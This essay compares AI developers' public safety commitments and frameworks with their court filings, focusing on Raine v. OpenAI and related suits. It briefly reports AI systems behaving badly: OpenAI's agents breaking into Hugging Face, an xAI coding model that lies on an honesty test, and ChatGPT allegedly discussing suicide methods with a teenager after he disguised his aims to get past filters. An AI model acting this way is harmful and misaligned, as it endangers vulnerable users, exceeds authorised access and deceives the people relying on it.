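# AI Developers' Arguments in Court Compared with Their Public Safety Commitments

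## What AI companies have promised and what a court filing commits them to

AI developers discuss the safety of their products publicly in pledges, policies and explanations for users and the press. Their lawyers and executives also address it in lawsuits, as defendants or plaintiffs, and in comments to regulators and filings for investors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, have done both. Their public and legal statements do not always match, which may be because a company broke a promise or because of ordinary court procedure.

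On 25 November 2025, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that "We have safeguards in place to help people, especially teens." The same day, its lawyers replied in a San Francisco court to the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. They wrote that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2025) and that OpenAI's terms forbid using the product for "suicide" or "self-harm" (quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*).

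These statements could both be true, though many readers will feel that they clash. The first is about what OpenAI does for its users in general, and the second is about the cause of one death. To judge such a pair, a reader needs to know what the company had promised and what a lawyer's reply to a lawsuit is for.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names all seven companies. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Neither xAI nor Character.AI joined in either round.

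In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward people who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what each major model can and cannot do, study societal risks such as harm to children and loss of privacy, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

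Two clauses limit these promises. Commitments that mention particular models cover only models more powerful than the best on the market at the time, so the testing promise did not apply to products already on sale that summer. The companies also intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whether a state or European law would count.

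The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made public on 21 May 2024 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are narrower and more specific. The first sixteen signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but not Character.AI. Each signatory promised to publish, before the next summit in France, a safety framework linking its models' dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it would apply. The framework had to name thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep a risk below its threshold.

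The Seoul text's promise not to deploy goes further than any White House commitment. But the signatories also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve in the future", provided they explained the changes publicly. The Seoul text therefore allows a company to rewrite its framework if it gives its reasons, although the promise not to deploy remains in the text.

### The companies' own frameworks in late 2026

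Anthropic wrote the first of these policies in September 2023 and has revised it often. On 2 December 2026 it still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company pledges to do the first but writes that it "cannot commit" to doing the second alone. Even its own roadmap goals are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", against which it will openly grade its progress.

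The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks three areas in which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards. In August, a month after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Constantin (2026) had already reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), the company's most recent account of its practice, describes sandboxes for research, close monitoring of models in internal use, and protections against misuse after release.

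Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher quotes this commitment in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay drawing on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Meta published a Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, mostly placeholders by Gallagher's account, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. Character.AI's public promises instead concern how teenagers may use its product.

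### From promise to legal duty

California turned part of this practice into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first of its kind in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

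The most important requirement is that a company "comply with" its own framework. The company still decides most of what the framework contains, but ignoring the published text is now a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

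Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A California Assembly analysis lists that exemption among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban on misleading statements rewards companies for saying nothing about catastrophic risk. That concern is fair for interviews and blog posts but weaker for model releases, because a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model.

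The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few causes, such as a model helping with weapons or escaping control. One teenager's death falls far outside that definition. The Raine family, who sued in August 2025, before Newsom signed the bill, relied on the older law of negligence, product liability and wrongful death.

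The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not listed, so it has to show compliance by other means. The code's text, as hosted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories with the most advanced models to a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework".

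Two of the companies have responded by keeping their voluntary commitments and their legal obligations in separate documents. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its Californian and European obligations, and wrote that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic had already published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls that document much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, and objects that the detailed promises now have no legal force while the enforceable ones are vague. The objection is serious, but it may be too quick to accept that the voluntary policy has no legal force. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy fits the definition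 whatever its title.

### Who speaks in a legal document

Legal documents differ in who is responsible for the statements in them, what the consequences are if a statement is false, and whether the speaker could have stayed silent. The table shows how US federal rules treat each type of document; state courts mostly follow similar rules.

| Document | Who speaks | Penalty for falsehood | Could the speaker have stayed silent? |
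|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Plaintiff's lawyers | Court sanctions for factual claims without a basis | Yes |
| Answer | Defendant's lawyers | Court sanctions, as for a complaint | No: silence risks losing by default |
| Motion to dismiss | Defendant's lawyers | Court sanctions, though most of the content is legal argument | Yes, by filing an answer instead |
| Sworn declaration | A named witness, in writing | Prosecution for perjury | Usually |
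| Testimony | A named witness, under questioning | Prosecution for perjury | Often not: a subpoena can compel it |
| Amicus brief (from an outsider to the case) | The outsider's lawyers | Court discipline, rarely | Yes |
| Regulatory comment | The company, often through policy staff | Prosecution for a knowing, material lie to a federal agency | Yes |
| Prospectus | The company; its directors share liability | Investor lawsuits; prosecution if wilful | Not if it wants to sell shares to the public |

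The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, sets out Florida's allegations, which are not findings. A defendant responds to a complaint with an answer, in which it admits or denies each allegation, because any it fails to deny count as admitted. It also lists its defences and may lose any it leaves out. Lawyers therefore plead in the alternative, which means they raise every defence that has some basis, even if two of them could not both be true. A defendant can also file counterclaims in the same document as its answer and defences, as OpenAI (2025) did in response to a suit by Elon Musk.

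A motion to dismiss is even weaker evidence of what a company believes. The company's lawyers accept the plaintiff's facts only for the sake of argument, without admitting them, and contend that the law offers no remedy even if those facts are true.

OpenAI wrote in the Raine case that, as a defendant, it was "required to respond". Court rules did require some response to the allegations, but they did not require OpenAI to bring up its terms of use. Leaving out a defence does have its own disadvantages, however.

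### What there is to compare

Four topics come up in both the companies' public commitments and their court filings: risk, benefit, data use and control. Risk covers what harm a company says its systems can do and who is responsible for it. Benefit covers the good the company says they do. Data use covers what the company trains its systems on and what happens to users' conversations. Control covers who can direct, restrict or stop a system, whether the developer, a customer or a government. All four go back to the pledges of 2023 and 2024, which cover testing for danger, work on cancer and climate, privacy, and holding back a model that is too risky.

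The most confusion arises when a company announces that it does something to protect people and its lawyers then argue that it had no legal duty to do so. These statements are consistent, because the announcement describes the company's conduct, while the legal argument concerns what a court may enforce, and for whom. Similarly, someone who clears the snow from a whole street every winter can truthfully tell a judge that no neighbour could have sued if the snow had stayed.

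Some of the confusion comes from the word "duty". The introduction to the 2023 White House text states that "Companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe". This means a moral or civic duty, and the commitments that follow are expressly voluntary. A signatory that later denies in court that it has a duty is using the word in its legal sense.

The distinction has limits. Under American negligence law, a company that takes on a protective task can become liable for doing it carelessly, particularly if people relied on it. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. A company's defence is consistent with its promise if it argues only that it had no legal duty to act, but not if it argues that it never did what it promised or that nobody could.

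A four-step scale is enough to sort the pairs of statements. Two statements are compatible when a company could fully stand by both before the same audience. Anthropic's position on military use is an example from the topic of control. The company had publicly set limits on high-risk uses, and in February 2026 it insisted on contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons despite a threat of blacklisting, as Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* describes.

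Two statements differ in emphasis when both can be true but each leaves out what the other stresses. OpenAI's public and court statements of 25 November 2025 differ in this way. The company wrote publicly about its own safeguards, while its lawyers focused in court on Raine's earlier history and his breach of the terms. The lawyers also cited more than 100 times that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help.

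Some companies' safety commitments have changed over time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 version narrowed this commitment. Anthropic would now delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise it, but that people easily took it for a binding promise. Those who did have reason to feel let down, but a fair comparison still sets a court filing from 2026 beside the policy in force on the day it was filed.

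xAI's release of a coding model appears to contradict the company's own framework, although no court was involved. The framework, dated August 2025, barred xAI from deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher writes that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. The release would be consistent with the framework if it exempted coding models, but Gallagher mentions no such exemption, and argues that the danger of losing control is greater in models that act on a user's behalf.

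## What a legal argument can reveal about a company's sincerity

xAI chose to release its coding model, so the release is fair evidence of how seriously it took its own threshold. Court filings are harder to read. A company that fully intends to keep its safety commitments and one that has no such intention may hire the same law firm and file nearly the same answer. A divergence counts against a company's sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would have been more likely to produce it.

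### The case for discounting what lawyers write

Lawyers write a defence to advance the client's cause, not to state what the client believes. According to the official comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.3 Diligence*, one state's version of a national model rule, lawyers should act "with zeal in advocacy upon the client's behalf" and use whatever lawful and ethical measures the client's cause requires.

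Court procedure also encourages careful lawyers to raise every plausible argument at the start, before either side has seen the other's documents, because it allows pleading in the alternative and penalises omissions. Rule 8 in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2022) lists affirmative defences, which would defeat or reduce a claim even if the allegations were true. They include contributory negligence and assumption of risk, which shift attention to the injured person's conduct. Under Rule 12, reproduced in Justia's *Rules of Civil Procedure*, a defendant can permanently lose certain objections, such as the objection that it is in the wrong court, by leaving them out of its first motion.

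Judges do not treat contradictions between a party's alternative arguments as lies. In *Savage v. Secure First Credit Union* (2016), the Eleventh Circuit reversed a trial judge's ruling that a plaintiff could not plead alternative claims. It quoted a standard treatise's statement that inconsistency in pleadings "does not necessarily mean dishonesty", because a party may be unsure of the facts or the law. The same reasoning applies to a company that denies its chatbot caused a death and adds that, if it did, the user had broken the terms of use.

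Denials of fact are harder to excuse as zealous advocacy than legal theories are. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the evidence supports its factual denials or that they are reasonably based on belief or a lack of information. Rule 8 also requires a party that disputes only part of an allegation to admit the rest. If a company flatly denied in court a fact published on its own website, its lawyer's duty to advocate zealously would not explain the denial.

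### The case against discounting it

The client has more say than this account suggests. The model rule in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) requires lawyers to follow the client's decisions about the objectives of a case and whether to settle, and to consult the client about the means. The comment in Massachusetts's *Rules of Professional Conduct* gives the client "ultimate authority" over the purposes of the representation. Even the Minnesota comment on zeal says that a lawyer need not "press for every advantage that might be realized for a client".

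So a company can tell its lawyers to contest causation and leave a dead teenager's own conduct out of it.

Not every paragraph of a filing reflects the company's considered opinion. Lawyers choose many of the legal tactics, and executives may approve a strategy without reading every line. Dropping a defence can also be expensive for investors, who may not share the founders' scruples. Settlement is particularly hard to interpret, because a company might settle to keep the other side from obtaining more internal documents or simply to compensate a family.

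### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied when an interested party's statements deserve belief. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes "cheap talk" as communication in which nobody can verify the information and the speaker can lie without direct cost. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects both. The message reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and the receiver can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

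Suppose that a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A regulator wants to place exactly as much trust in the model as it deserves, while the developer always wants 0.1 more than that. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each, so the regulator could not keep believing them. The regulator can believe a cruder report in which the developer says only whether safety is below or above 0.3. It then sets its trust at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose model scores exactly 0.3 would like trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two reports. If its model is safer than that, it prefers to report "above", and if its model is less safe, it prefers to report "below", so it has no reason to misreport. If the developer wanted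 at least 0.25 more trust than its model deserved, the regulator could learn nothing from its reports.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describes the extreme case, in which the two sides' interests are directly opposed and talk is no more informative than babbling. A defendant and a plaintiff arguing over damages come close to that. A company and the readers of its safety page have more in common, since both want the product to be safe, but the company also gains from looking safer than it is.

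*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how an action can be convincing where words are not. In its example, an employer cannot tell workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2. Education does not affect output, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who bought 1.5 units would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they would get without education, so they don't buy it. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do. The employer is therefore right to treat the education as a sign of higher productivity, and the same holds for any requirement between 1 and 2.

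Education works as a signal because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, Spence notes, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. An expensive gesture by an AI company is therefore not automatically evidence of good faith. Accepting legal responsibility for injuries comes closer to meeting Spence's condition, because a developer that maintains its safeguards should expect fewer injured users, and so pay less in damages, than one that plans to neglect them.

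Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down, and they sort them by how the cost arises:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
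- *Sunk costs* fall at the outset, as with heavy investment in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* fall later and continue, as with ongoing verification of AI systems.
- *Reducible costs* fall at the outset, but the sender can recover some of them over time, as with research into models that are easier to interpret.

On this scheme, a published safety framework ties a company's hands only to the extent that rewriting it would be embarrassing. The brief's example from industry is Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its Claude model. It counts this as an installment cost because the company gave up possible revenue.

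Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release the model broadly, instead giving selected technology partners access to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. Holding the model back was probably a real sacrifice, but what it shows about the company's sincerity is open to dispute. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* finds the company's actions quite understandable on economic grounds, and points out that rivals copy and commoditise leading models once they are released. A company worried about copying would have a commercial reason to hold a model back.

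### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule can express this reasoning in numbers. After a reader sees a company's legal position, the odds that the company is insincere equal the earlier odds multiplied by how often insincere companies take that position, divided by how often sincere ones do. The example below uses invented percentages and starts from even odds.

| Position | Insincere companies taking it | Sincere companies taking it | Ratio | Chance of insincerity if taken | Chance of insincerity if not taken |
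|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard defence | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| Optional position | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% | 33% |

A standard defence is only weak evidence that a company is insincere, because nearly every company raises it. Five such defences, treated as independent, would raise the chance of insincerity only to about 57%, whereas one optional position raises it to 75%. The five defences are not independent, because the same lawyers choose them together.

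The last column shows that readers have good reason to think better of a company that leaves out a defence almost everyone raises, even though raising it would have told them almost nothing. The results also depend on how suspicious the reader was at the start. A reader who began with a 20% suspicion would reach only 43% after seeing the optional position.

Nobody has measured the real percentages, so the calculation cannot establish whether any company is sincere. It does show that readers should give most weight to positions a company could have left out and to those that work against its own interests. Counterclaims, briefs in other people's cases and unprompted letters to regulators are all optional. Some optional positions count in a company's favour, as when Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite the Pentagon's threat to blacklist it.

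Spence's model describes people who enter a market too rarely to have a reputation to protect. AI developers, however, are often in court, and a position that wins one case may make their next promise less believable. Even a standard filing can therefore hurt a developer's reputation, though probably only a little, because few customers read it.

### Why the law rarely holds a company to a blog post

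Two legal rules punish inconsistency, but both mainly concern what a party tells a court. Judicial estoppel can stop a party from reversing a position on which it has already won. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001, reproduced on FindLaw). In a 1970s dispute over lobster fishing, the two states agreed that "Middle of the River" in a 1740 royal decree meant the middle of the river's main channel, and the Court approved a settlement based on that reading. In 2000 New Hampshire claimed that the border ran along Maine's shore instead, which would have given it a naval shipyard. The Court barred New Hampshire from making the new claim.

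Judges generally ask whether a party's later position clearly contradicts its earlier one, whether a court accepted the earlier one, and whether the party would gain unfairly by switching. The Supreme Court declined to make these factors fixed requirements. It left the decision to each court's discretion and allowed for honest mistakes by the parties. Federal appeals courts still weigh the factors differently.

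Judicial estoppel normally doesn't apply to a blog post, because the company did not publish it in a legal proceeding and no court relied on it. The doctrine could matter between two lawsuits. If a developer won the first by persuading a judge that it closely controls how customers use its model, it would have trouble arguing in the second that such control is impossible. The risk would be much lower if it had lost the first case.

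A judicial admission is a formal concession of fact within a lawsuit. It generally binds the party for the rest of that case unless the court lets the party withdraw it. A defendant can make one by failing to deny an allegation, unless the allegation concerns the amount of damages. If the defendant truthfully says it lacks the knowledge to answer, that counts as a denial.

A plaintiff can quote a company's safety page in the complaint, and the company will usually have to admit that it published the words. It does not have to admit that they are true or that they created a legal duty. The plaintiff can still offer the page as evidence, but the company may explain it, contradict it, or call it puffery, meaning a statement too vague for anyone to rely on.

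### What tobacco and oil companies said in public and in private

The best-known comparisons of corporate statements set public claims beside internal documents. In *United States v. Philip Morris*, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the major American cigarette makers had for decades publicly denied dangers they acknowledged privately. At one of them, Brown & Williamson, the top lawyer wrote in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed it was not.

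Supran and Oreskes (2017), two historians of science at Harvard, made a more systematic comparison for the oil industry. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* analysed 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications, and 36 "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces) from *The New York Times*. One author coded every document for whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and caused by humans. Both authors then separately coded a random sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall position 89% of the time.

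Among ExxonMobil documents that took a position on human-caused climate change, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents acknowledged it. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public, but they took no view on the legal investigations under way at the time.

The figure for internal documents depends heavily on Supran and Oreskes's decision to excuse some early doubt. They excused doubt about whether the planet was warming in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt about human causes in those from 1995 or earlier, because the UN's climate panel had not yet settled those points. Without that allowance, only 17% of the internal documents simply acknowledged the problem, and 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt. This weakens the contrast with the advertisements but doesn't remove it, because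 the company's staff discussed both the evidence and its gaps, while its advertisements mostly presented the gaps.

ExxonMobil denied that it had suppressed research and pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists. Supran and Oreskes accepted that this defence accurately described the scientific papers and internal documents, but they objected to the advertisements. Swarup, a company vice president, then published *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) in the same journal as their study. He objected that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and did not clearly distinguish Exxon from Mobil, which were separate companies for much of the period.

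Supran and Oreskes (2020) replied in *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, and that a new analysis of 1,448 advertisements strengthened their finding. They also noted that Swarup relied on a review that ExxonMobil had paid for to defend itself in lawsuits. The Rockefeller Family Fund supported their original study.

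Swarup's point about separate companies was the better one, because one firm's memo cannot show what another firm believed. The reply partly answers it by citing a 1983 Mobil report, which noted considerable scientific uncertainty but also warned that burning fossil fuels could raise the earth's temperature and flood coastal cities.

A company can also mislead without denying anything. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021), a later study of 180 documents, found that ExxonMobil publicly overemphasised certain terms, including climate "risk" and consumer "demand" for energy, and avoided others. OpenAI's public and court statements about Adam Raine differed in emphasis in a similar way, but two statements from one day cannot establish a pattern as that large body of documents did.

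The analogy with AI has limits. Unlike the tobacco memos, safety pages and court filings are written for outsiders, so a gap between them does not reveal what a company privately believes. The oil advertisements cast doubt on a danger, whereas AI developers publicly acknowledge that their technology is dangerous in general and then deny in court that it caused a particular harm. Supran and Oreskes could also use the UN panel's reports to determine when doubt had stopped being reasonable. Anyone who applied their method to chatbots and suicide would have to choose that date without such a guide.

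## Defences that blame misuse or deny a duty to warn

One of OpenAI's defences in *Raine v. OpenAI* is that Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT was "unforeseeable". A fair test of that claim is what OpenAI and outside researchers knew about such use by the time he died in April 2025.

### The Raine family's complaint

Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the complaint as summarised in Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. His parents allege that the conversations became more personal and that by January 2025 the chatbot was discussing methods of suicide with him. They call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". According to their complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Raine, and ChatGPT mentioned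 suicide 1,275 times.

The 200 flags matter most to the negligence claim, because they suggest that OpenAI had the means to notice that a user was in danger. The 1,275 mentions of suicide would include any replies that urged someone to call a crisis line, so the total alone doesn't show how many replies did harm.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's lawyers replied on 25 November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Carrier Management reports that they cited his statements to the chatbot that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. He had also written that people he trusted ignored his cries for help. The lawyers added that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

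OpenAI's lawyers listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product among the possible causes of Adam Raine's death, in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. They also argued that Raine had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

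If a jury agrees that ChatGPT did not cause the death, the whole suit fails. Misuse is a more limited defence. A manufacturer in California must generally allow for misuse that it could reasonably foresee, so misuse defeats a product claim only if it was unforeseeable. That is probably why the list includes the word "unforeseeable". Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages. For example, if a jury puts 30% of the fault on the user, the damages fall by 30%.

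The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

In its public post that day, OpenAI promised to make its case "respectfully" and warned that its response contained "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances". It also complained that the family had quoted his chats selectively. The post doesn't mention misuse or the terms of use, so anyone who read only the post would not have expected OpenAI to argue that Adam had broken its rules.

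### The defences beside OpenAI's public statements

By then, OpenAI had written in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, that people were turning to ChatGPT for life advice, coaching and support, some of them "in the midst of acute crises". The next day, a company spokesperson conceded that safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*.

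| OpenAI's defence | What OpenAI had said publicly | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT referred Raine to help more than 100 times | ChatGPT directs people in distress to crisis helplines | Compatible |
| Raine had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT | People in acute crisis turn to ChatGPT | Compatible |
| Raine disguised his intentions to get past the filters | Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Different emphasis |
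| Raine broke terms that forbid use for self-harm | OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to signs of distress | Different emphasis |
| Raine's use was "unforeseeable" | People in acute crisis turn to ChatGPT | Contradiction, if OpenAI relies on it |

Raine may have hidden his purpose to get past the filters, as the lawyers argued. The safeguards may also have weakened over months of use, which the spokesperson admitted can happen in long conversations. A jury would need to consider both possibilities to divide the fault between the user and the product.

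OpenAI's terms of use prohibit using ChatGPT "for" self-harm. If that means only asking for methods or encouragement, the rule is consistent with training ChatGPT to support people in distress. But if it also covers a teenager who confides that he wants to die, OpenAI would be treating the conversations its safeguards are meant to handle as breaches of its terms.

OpenAI's claim that this use was unforeseeable is the hardest to defend, because its own terms-of-use defence undermines it. The terms forbade using ChatGPT for suicide, and a company has little reason to ban a use it cannot foresee. If the complaint is right, OpenAI's monitoring system was also already flagging mentions of suicide.

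Published research also supports this. Plaintiffs in related ChatGPT cases cited several articles in a petition reproduced with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The articles include Chin and colleagues' study of chatbots as emotional support and Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon's *Your robot therapist is not your therapist*, both from 2023. In March 2025, the month before Raine died, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published their own research on people's emotional use of ChatGPT.

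OpenAI could reply that it foresaw lonely or distressed users in general, but not a teenager who would spend months working around its safeguards. This narrower claim is more plausible, since most of this research concerned emotional reliance rather than suicide, but it is a weaker defence because courts don't usually require a manufacturer to have foreseen the exact sequence of events.

For now, OpenAI's pleading should not count much against its sincerity. Misuse and the user's own fault are standard defences, and "unforeseeable" appears in a list joined by "and/or", a common way to plead in the alternative. It would count for more if OpenAI's witnesses told a jury that the company had never expected suicidal teenagers to confide in ChatGPT.

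A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 is relevant to the family's claim about design. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that it described "interactions with real people" as competition for the product. Yet when OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, it wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT*. A company can compete for people's time without wanting them to become dependent, and one phrase is weak evidence of intent. But the strategy paper dates from the months when Raine was using ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not write it for the public.

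### The coordinated California cases

No court has yet ruled on the misuse defence in a reported decision. Plaintiffs in seven other California cases asked for one judge to handle their suits and Raine's together. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and a bank suing in another case opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request and combined twelve cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431).

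The order halted all twelve cases and barred further challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over. It also made OpenAI's separate request for a stay unnecessary. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published later that month, told readers to expect more cases and asked them to "reserve judgment" while the facts emerged in court. In May, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) still described the twelve cases as pending.

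OpenAI probably welcomed the delay, but most of the plaintiffs wanted coordination too, so its support for the request is weak evidence of its motives. The effect on the defences matters more, because the petitioners expected OpenAI to raise the same ones in every case, and one judge's view of misuse could now affect a dozen families or more.

In a related federal case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and then himself blames ChatGPT for both deaths. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because of a similar one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He refused on 13 April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal claims, as Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* records. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to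 blame.

### Tumbler Ridge and the decision not to call the police

Raine's conversations were about harming himself, but the cases from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, concern harm to other people and what OpenAI should have done once it knew of a possible danger. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two members of her family at home and six people at the local secondary school, then killed herself.

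OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence, but it had not told the police. She opened a second account and kept using the chatbot.

Accounts of that decision differ. OpenAI's staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it, according to press reports summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia makes the more serious allegation that the company's reviewers recommended telling the police, and that Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) explains that the province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. If the province is right, OpenAI's leaders chose not to act on a danger their own experts had seen, whereas staff who made the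 decision themselves may only have misjudged a difficult case.

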